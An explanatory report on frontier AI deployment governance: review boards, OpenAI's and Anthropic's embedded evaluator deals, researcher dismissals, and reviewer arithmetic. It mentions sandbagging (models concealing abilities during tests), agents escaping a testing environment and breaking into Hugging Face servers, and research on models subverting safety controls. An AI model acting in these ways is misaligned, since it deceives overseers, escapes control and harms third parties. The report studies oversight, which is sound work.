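# Do multi-party review boards improve frontier AI deployment decisions?

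## Who decides whether a frontier AI model is released

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test each new model for dangerous abilities and then decide whether to put it to use, which is called a deployment decision. A model can be deployed externally, to customers or the public, or internally, where the company may use it to write code, run experiments or help train its successor.

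Before a frontier AI model is released, someone has to judge whether the deployment justification, meaning the company's reasons for going ahead and the evidence behind them, is good enough. At present, the people who judge it mostly work for the company or sit on its board. A multi-party review board would give the job to people from different organisations, roles or fields, in the hope that one member notices what another has missed. This may fail if members have a shared blind spot, a flaw they all miss for the same reason, such as common training or reliance on the same test results. Members can also have conflicts of interest, such as pay, shares or hoped-for work, that give them a stake in the outcome. It is still unclear whether such boards catch bad reasons that a single reviewer would let pass, and how much conflicts of interest weaken their reviews.

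### One justification, two possible verdicts

In February 2026, Anthropic faced an awkward judgement about AI R&D-4, a threshold then in its safety policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that a model would cross this threshold once it could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. Anthropic would then have to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend, and explained how the company had dealt with them.

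On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

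A reviewer could accept this argument because the company admitted its weak point and did extra work to compensate for it. Another reviewer could send it back because a subjective judgement by the model's own maker is weak evidence for a claim that spares the maker a burdensome duty. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic later rewrote the policy partly because burdensome duties had given it a motive not to declare thresholds crossed. Two weeks after the announcement, Anthropic replaced AI R&D-4 with a more demanding threshold and dropped the commitment to write an affirmative case.

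### Improper reasons, weak evidence and safety cases

An improper reason is one that should not count towards calling a model safe. For example, "Our rival launches next week" may be true and very important to the sales team, but it has no bearing on whether the model is dangerous.

A poorly grounded reason is relevant but not supported by the evidence offered. For example, Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A low score on such a test is relevant to safety but is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. Anthropic judged that the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

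Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for the argument that the company's systems add relatively little risk, given the risks that other companies' systems already pose. There is a serious case for considering this argument. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while the rest carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. But every company can cite its competitors' risks in this way, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the whole industry. Anthropic allows the argument but requires more people to approve a decision that relies heavily on it.

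The most orderly way to justify deployment is with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Stelling and colleagues list three kinds of argument that safety cases for frontier AI typically rely on. In an inability argument, the company claims that the model lacks the dangerous ability. In a control argument, it claims that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had that ability, and in an alignment argument, that the model is unlikely to attempt harmful actions. A defeater is a specific doubt that undermines a step in the case unless it is resolved. For instance, a reviewer might object to an inability argument on the grounds that the model concealed its ability during testing, which researchers call sandbagging, or challenge a control argument by producing a prompt that gets past the filter. Much of a board's useful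 work would be finding defeaters and judging whether the company has answered them.

A false approval allows a deployment that reviewers should have stopped, and a false refusal stops one they should have allowed. A board "improves" decisions if it produces fewer false approvals while keeping false refusals and delay tolerable. The definition includes false refusals because a board could avoid every false approval by refusing every deployment.

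Suppose that 10 of 100 proposed deployments are unsafe. A single reviewer approves 4 of the unsafe ones and refuses 5 of the 90 safe ones. A board approves 2 of the unsafe ones and refuses 9 of the safe ones. If *H* is the average harm of a false approval, *B* is the benefit lost in a false refusal and *D* is the total loss from the extra delay, the board is an improvement only if 2*H* > 4*B* + *D*. The board is clearly better for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because *H* is so large, but it may well be worse for a minor update to a chatbot. These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to get because a false approval that happens to cause no harm looks like a correct one.

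### OpenAI: advice from inside, oversight from the board

At OpenAI, a release decision begins with tests that indicate whether a model may have reached a higher tier of risk, for example in cyberattack or in chemical and biological weapons. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, staff then write what is effectively a deployment justification. It documents why the remaining risk is acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold.

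OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders from different functions, recommends the safeguards that a deployment needs, according to the company's *Preparedness Framework*. Its recommendations are not binding, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them. The company may ask outside experts for opinions to assist the group, but it does not promise to. Under the first version of the framework, the chief executive appointed the group's members for one-year terms, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

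The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, who would have helped oversee his own management. A reorganisation that September removed him. The Decoder listed the new members as Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who chairs the committee, Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. All four had made their careers outside OpenAI but sat on its board. Management briefs the committee on major releases, and the committee, together with the full board, can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. This power is not evidence that the committee has delayed a release, but it and the board did review the safety assessment of the o1 model,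 according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*.

The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company and owns a significant share of it. On 9 September 2026 the Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was also joining the company's board, but according to the Foundation's announcement he is only a non-voting observer there.

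Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests frontier models, where he will recuse himself from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He brings technical knowledge and a record of taking catastrophic risk seriously to the committee. His appointment does not make it a multi-party board in any strong sense, because he sits on it as a director of the Foundation and no outside organisation appointed him.

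### Anthropic: two people decide, and others hear of it

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the current version took effect on 8 July. Under it, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and its reasons for proceeding. Internal experts draft the report, colleagues check it for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment that follows from it. They then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board of directors and to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

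So the board and the Trust ordinarily learn of a release decision without taking part in it. The exception is when marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, in which case both must explicitly approve the Risk Report. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, it publishes a separate analysis but does not promise a full Risk Report. Williams and Freund, who at first disliked the rewrite but came to view it fairly positively, still thought that Anthropic could have required board sign-off above some level of capability. That requirement would add little burden, and it is hard to see a good argument against it.

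At Anthropic, the two people who decide on a release are both insiders who co-founded the company. They are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, who became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, according to the website AI Productivity.

Outsiders appear on the board, which has seven seats. The pseudonymous loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, set out who filled them on 7 October:

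- Common shareholders elect two directors, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president.
- Holders of voting preferred shares elect one, Yasmin Razavi.
- The Trust elects four. Its directors were Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, the former White House official Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The fourth seat was empty.

When Narasimhan was appointed, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust now made up a majority of the board. With one of their seats vacant, they held three of the six filled seats. The chief executive breaks ties, so the Trust's directors could all vote the same way on a disputed release and still lose. *Who controls powerful AI?*, KSL's report on the papers Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, lists Narasimhan and Liddell as the members of the board's safety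 and risk committee.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five members who have no financial interest in the company and whose main power is to select and remove its directors. Existing trustees consult Anthropic about new trustees but make the final choice themselves. In October 2026 the Trust had four trustees, all from outside the company: Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the Trust; Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security; former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke; and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* reports that Stubbs filled one of two vacancies.

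In April 2026 the Trust gained the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, along with a right to regular briefings. It still has no general power to stop a release. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* shows from the same filing that the Trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. It can replace directors, who can replace the chief executive, but that would be a slow way to stop a launch planned for the following week.

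Under the filing, Anthropic's seven co-founders have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the planned sale of shares to public investors to put increasing pressure on the whole arrangement.

### Google DeepMind: two internal councils

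Google DeepMind uses two councils, according to *How to design an AI ethics board* by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier. The Responsibility and Safety Council recommends whether to continue developing or deploying a model and what safety conditions to attach. The AGI Safety Council works closely with it on extreme risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. This description predates the other two companies' current documents and includes no list of members, no rule for appointing them and no seat for an outsider, so it isn't enough evidence to count either council as a multi-party board.

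AI companies are often vague about who decides whether to release a model. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management, including practice in aviation and nuclear power. In most of the frameworks, they could not tell who made the final decision or held a veto. The median score for risk governance was 20%, while a company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. The study graded written commitments, not conduct, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published new documents since. The gap is still revealing, because companies don't need a scientific breakthrough to name the person who decides.

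### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that uses Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

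1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
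3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duty, although Trump called it morally binding. The signatories named no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard points out, but agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. Each company therefore seems free to choose its own auditor.

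The larger gap for deployment decisions is that none of the four layers gives an outsider a vote on whether a model is released. All four concern whether controls work and whether someone fixes them when they do not. The fourth layer may also change little at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had board safety committees.

### Four bodies that people confuse

News reports use "independent oversight" to describe many different arrangements. One is a board committee made up of directors, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The committee has real authority because the board has power over management, but its members also owe duties to the organisation they govern. Even a director who is not employed by the company is therefore not an outside party in the way that a regulator or a rival's engineer would be.

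An outside auditor works for a separate organisation and examines a company's controls or claims, but someone else decides how to act on the findings. The audit can be narrow. Roughly once a year, for example, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the main procedures in its policy, but the review does not cover whether the resulting decisions were sound. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a company with access to some of its internal systems and staff. They see more than visiting auditors, but this access does not in itself give them a vote on release.

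An advisory ethics board gives its opinion to directors or managers, who can disregard it. Microsoft's Aether committee, for example, advises the company's leadership on the challenges and opportunities of AI. Not all ethics boards are only advisory, however. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram.

A joint board would have members from several organisations, perhaps other developers, auditors, universities and government, who would decide together. This is the fullest form of a multi-party review board, and none of the three companies has one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest in independence, but it chooses directors and does not rule on releases. Anthropic writes that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties governed all frontier developers and determined which safety arguments were adequate.

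### Five choices in designing a board

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier divide the design of a review board into five choices, including who sits on it. They reason about how each choice would affect the risk that AI poses to society but do not measure the effect, so their scheme is best used as a list of what to specify when setting up a board.

A review board might advise leadership, oversee development and deployment, interpret the company's ethical principles, take measures against extreme risks, or select directors. A board that oversees deployment could review a model's risks itself, check someone else's review, or commission a new one. These tasks require different skills, and trustees who are good at choosing directors may be unable to spot a flawed test of a model's ability to design a pathogen.

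Review boards also differ in legal structure. An internal board is part of the company, while an external one is a separate legal entity, usually tied to the company by contract. The three authors see several advantages in an external board. The contract can bind the company, the company's internal incentives affect board members less, and the same board could serve more than one developer. This last advantage offers a practical way to create a joint board, because several companies could sign contracts with a single reviewing body.

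The third choice is membership, which involves both expertise and independence. These can conflict because the people who best understand frontier models have often worked for the companies that make them, as Christiano has. The fourth choice is how the board makes decisions, including whether the company must obey them. At OpenAI and Anthropic, directors can overrule management, while the Safety Advisory Group and the outside reviewers can only make recommendations.

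Resources are the fifth choice and the easiest to neglect. Reviewers need time, staff and access to evidence, and a company in a hurry has reason to limit all three. Under Anthropic's policy, an external reviewer receives the Risk Report within a week after the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the external review before the board and the Trust conduct theirs, and that it may later require this.

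## What reviewers are allowed to see and publish

Reviewers can judge only what they see, and the company under review usually chooses what to show them. Suppose management tells a board, in a ten-page summary, that a new model scored too low on a test of biological knowledge to help anyone build a weapon. The board can ask whether the score supports that conclusion. But it would need the test records to find out whether the testers ran the test several times and reported only the lowest score. The board also couldn't tell from the summary whether managers had set the launch date before testing began and would have accepted almost any result. People rarely write down reasons they would be embarrassed to defend, so the board might learn this only by talking to someone who was there.

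A careful reader can still learn a lot from a document alone. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, criticises the sample size and framing of a survey that Anthropic used as evidence. But METR has often had more than the document. When it reviewed a pilot report on sabotage in 2025, Anthropic gave it existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR (2026) later read the unredacted version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for the redactions. METR tries to mark the conclusions that draw on non-public evidence, so readers know which ones they have to take on trust.

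MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, an organisation launched in January 2026 under the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, defined four "AI Assurance Levels" and argued that credible audits depend on deep access. The levels are an attempt to turn the link between access and confidence into a scale. Such a scale would be useful to a review board even if its exact steps are debatable, because "independently assessed" can describe anything from an afternoon spent reading a document to months of work inside the company.

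An evaluator who has full access but no right to publish may help the company fix its problems, but nobody outside can tell whether it did. OpenAI used to keep tight control over publication. In its reply to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it wrote that it reported outside testers' findings in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models, "where possible and relevant", and it had the final say on what went in.

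For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote private reports to the companies, which then approved the non-public information that could appear in the public version. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That statement is useful because readers otherwise can't tell whether the omitted material is a trade secret or the main finding.

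### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies host embedded evaluators and let them publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". But in private talks as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express based on unnamed sources. They feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

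Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic replied that it did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with before. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. By 8 October, according to one of the sources, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

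A week later Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR writes its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and safety practices, and Anthropic cannot veto the findings. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal the withheld information.

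The categories include customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. CNA's longer article describes this material as off limits to METR, while an earlier CNA article and UA.News describe it only as grounds for redaction. The difference matters because evaluators who haven't seen the missing material can report that it is missing, but not whether it changes the conclusion.

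METR's access is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.
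- In the second tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, which they can publicly challenge.
- The third tier adds employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the second.

Anthropic is also working on an arrangement with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and was in talks with others.

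There are reasons to start a new evaluator at the lowest level. Anthropic would otherwise be giving sensitive information to people it has never worked with, and an inexperienced evaluator may misread what it finds. But the levels also let Anthropic reward evaluators it likes. Anthropic will decide whether to promote SecureBio after a report that Anthropic itself must approve. A fixed promotion date, or a decision by someone outside Anthropic, would remove most of this problem.

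Anthropic compared the arrangement with banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Both arrangements give reviewers a desk and a laptop inside the company. Unlike a bank, which does not choose its regulator, Anthropic chose METR and set the tiers itself.

Since the announcement, METR has published two reviews of sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report, one on misalignment (20 October) and one on automated research (5 November), according to *Updates*, its list of publications. It is not clear whether METR used its new access for either one.

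### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI had given outside researchers access twice over the summer. In the first review, a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one person to test how well OpenAI monitored its own AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two saw internal code and documentation and spoke to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they used company devices that never left the premises. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but the public received only a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

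The second was an emergency in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood to investigate. The Indian Express reports that their planned two days at OpenAI grew to six, over three visits, because they kept finding gaps in the data. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, so a report written after the planned two days would have relied on less complete evidence.

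METR and Redwood then changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by its findings, praised the access they eventually got and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also acknowledged that concern about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. So a company may influence a report without using a veto, because the evaluators want other companies to give outsiders access.

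On 12 September Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to give embedded evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their agreements differ widely.

**Apollo Research** studies whether AI models secretly work against the people who control them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safety controls, which Apollo breaks down into four questions:

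1. Does training give models an incentive to subvert controls?
2. Can tests provoke them into doing it?
3. Have they tried it while in use inside the company?
4. Would their written reasoning give them away?

The third question bears directly on internal deployment.

Apollo will receive relevant code, datasets and records of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. It can also query checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can suggest employees to speak to, but may speak only to those OpenAI has authorised. If anyone else at OpenAI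 approaches the team, Apollo must tell the company before having a substantive conversation with them.

Apollo plans two public reports. The newsletter thezvi quotes the terms, and the oddest one covers conversations with OpenAI staff. If an engineer tells Apollo that her team cut a test short to meet a deadline, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Requiring confirmation is reasonable because one engineer may be mistaken or know only half the story. But it also lets OpenAI keep an embarrassing remark out of the reports when Apollo cannot establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI can also redact evidence that supports a conclusion, but not simply because the conclusion is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain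 how the redaction affects readers' ability to assess that conclusion.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run and examine checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring data. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this first assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment that METR proposed. According to thezvi, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on another assessment of the monitoring system but not on its scope.

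**Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks on site assessing the tests that OpenAI runs after a model's main training to detect misaligned behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will see selected models, the tests and their results, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases, and will speak to researchers who can provide context. They cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to do a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results inform decisions to release a model. This planned access to information about release decisions is closer to the work of a deployment review board than anything else in the four agreements.

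**Goodfire** specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs and will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes. That makes Goodfire closer to a technical contractor than to an auditor.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
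|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models, risks, incidents and safety practices | A separate, agreed subject for each assessor |
| People and time | Six METR staff | Apollo: six staff for four months. Transluce: six weeks |
| Access to records | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models and records relevant to the agreed subject |
| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo: employees whom OpenAI has authorised. Transluce: researchers who can provide context |
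| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR can publicly dispute | Confidential information. Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions |
| Employees' statements | No attestation rule reported | Apollo: OpenAI must attest to them, or Apollo must establish the point independently |
| Limits on publication | No veto over METR's findings | Transluce: no public results on internal-only models. Goodfire: mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

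No findings from the OpenAI assessments appear to have been published by early December 2026. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. It is unclear whether OpenAI had imposed new limits or the article described the November terms.

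### The dispute over Altman's pledge

Critics quickly compared the agreements with what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, complained that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). This objection is strong because evaluators can't ask for files they don't know exist, and employees often learn about such files from passing remarks in chat.

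thezvi points to a different gap, which is that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. At Anthropic, METR can assess the company's practices as well as its models. The newsletter still welcomed the agreements as useful work by credible partners. So did Nathan Calvin, another critic of their narrow scope, who called them reasonable collaborations. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) was harsher and objected that OpenAI had the final say on much of the investigation. Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, which the magazine discloses.

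OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that they have a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

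The lack of standards reasonably explains why OpenAI started small, but not why it started with less than its chief executive had promised two months earlier, especially since Anthropic had by then given METR far broader access without waiting for a standard. OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, which calls for less than that promise, and the published terms satisfy the accord better than the promise.

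Even generous access can leave evaluators with more material than they can read. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected METR's team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports while also designing its own tests. Krell's job may incline him to think that more auditing is needed, but the Hugging Face investigation supports his point. The investigators had so many records that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they described as much worse than those of human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong or overconfident.

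Reviewers don't necessarily have to read everything, just as auditors of company accounts don't check every invoice. A small team can learn a lot from a sample if it picks the sample itself and the company can't predict what it will pick. METR seems to have that freedom across most of Anthropic, and has it within a single training run at OpenAI.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

At the start of October 2026, while OpenAI was negotiating with its future assessors, it fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to his account in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR, but not what he had said or when. "To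 be clear, talking to METR was my job", he wrote. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. In a public letter, the three fired researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, as Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. They addressed the letter to OpenAI's board members, Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They feared that the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking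 freely about safety, and urged the company to keep its promise on outside evaluators.

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces in full. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They gave no details of the alleged violations, saying that the company generally keeps employment matters private. They denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said that many OpenAI researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations. They also promised to announce contracts with outside assessors within weeks, and announced them five weeks later.

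Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. The three have an obvious interest in calling their dismissal retaliation, as OpenAI does in denying it. The company may have found a serious leak that it can't describe without making it worse. No one has published evidence, such as a staff survey, that OpenAI's employees have become less candid with evaluators.

However, some of the effect on candour doesn't depend on who is right. An engineer meeting an Apollo researcher knows that OpenAI fired the man whose job was to talk to METR, and that he says he never learned which statement was the problem. If she can't tell what she is allowed to say, it is safer to say less. OpenAI could reduce this fear without discussing the three cases by publishing what employees may tell assessors and promising in writing not to punish anyone who follows those rules. Private interviews would also help. On 14 October,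 a day before Anthropic announced its arrangement, METR asked developers to allow them.

### Which reasons each level of access could expose

A board that reads only the company's own report will catch an improper reason if the company writes it down. Companies sometimes do this when they think the reason is respectable. In its marginal risk analysis, for example, Anthropic argues openly from what competitors are doing, and any reader can object. But no sensible company would write that it cut testing short because a rival was about to launch.

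Test records, model checkpoints and training data are much better for finding poorly grounded reasons. With them, Apollo could discover that OpenAI's tests were too weak to provoke subversion, and Transluce could discover that the tests didn't cover some kind of deception. Neither would learn why, because a thin set of tests looks the same whether the team ran out of ideas or a manager told it to stop. Dates in the records might arouse suspicion, for example if most of the planned tests were unfinished on the day of approval, but the evaluators would need to ask someone about it.

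Interviews can reveal the motive if the evaluator speaks to the right person and she is willing to talk. When the company approves the list of interviewees, it can leave that person out without the evaluator ever learning that she exists. Under Apollo's terms, even a frank answer about commercial pressure might not reach the public, because OpenAI would have to attest to it and there might be no other record of it. A question about launch dates could also be out of scope, because Apollo's contract is about whether models subvert controls.

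Employee-level access offers the best chance of finding an improper reason for a release, because it lets evaluators read material that wasn't written for them, such as "we need this out before their event" in a chat channel or project plan. But METR's access at Anthropic matches that of the risk assessment teams, who may have no part in the conversation where the chief executive settles the release date. If lawyers take part in that conversation, some of it may be legally privileged, and Anthropic can withhold privileged material. To catch improper reasons reliably, a review board would need to see the messages and minutes of the people who make the release decision, and to question them before they make it.

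## How many more flaws several reviewers find than one

Even a board with good access to records and staff can miss flaws in a deployment justification. Five reviewers might find far more flaws than one, or they might all miss the same weak step. Simple arithmetic shows how much these outcomes differ, and experiments in medicine and software engineering roughly indicate which is more realistic.

### Independent reviewers

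Suppose that every reviewer has the same chance, *p*, of noticing a given flaw, and that they work independently, so that one reviewer's miss makes another's no more likely. Each reviewer misses the flaw with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one of them notices it is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.3, one reviewer finds 30% of flaws, two find 51% and five find 83%. Later reviewers add less because earlier reviewers have already found many of the same flaws. The second adds 21 percentage points and the fifth adds only 7.

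The formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to spot, so it overestimates how many several reviewers will find. Suppose each reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing each flaw in one half and a 10% chance of noticing each flaw in the other half. One reviewer still finds 30% on average, but five find only 69%, because they often find the same easy flaws.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose 40% of flaws are invisible to everyone on the board. Each member finds half of the rest, which is 30% of all flaws. Tested one at a time, the members would seem exactly as good as the independent reviewers, but five of them together find only 58% of all flaws.

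| Reviewers | Flaws found, independent reviewers | Flaws found, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 3 | 66% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 58% |
| 10 | 97% | 60% |

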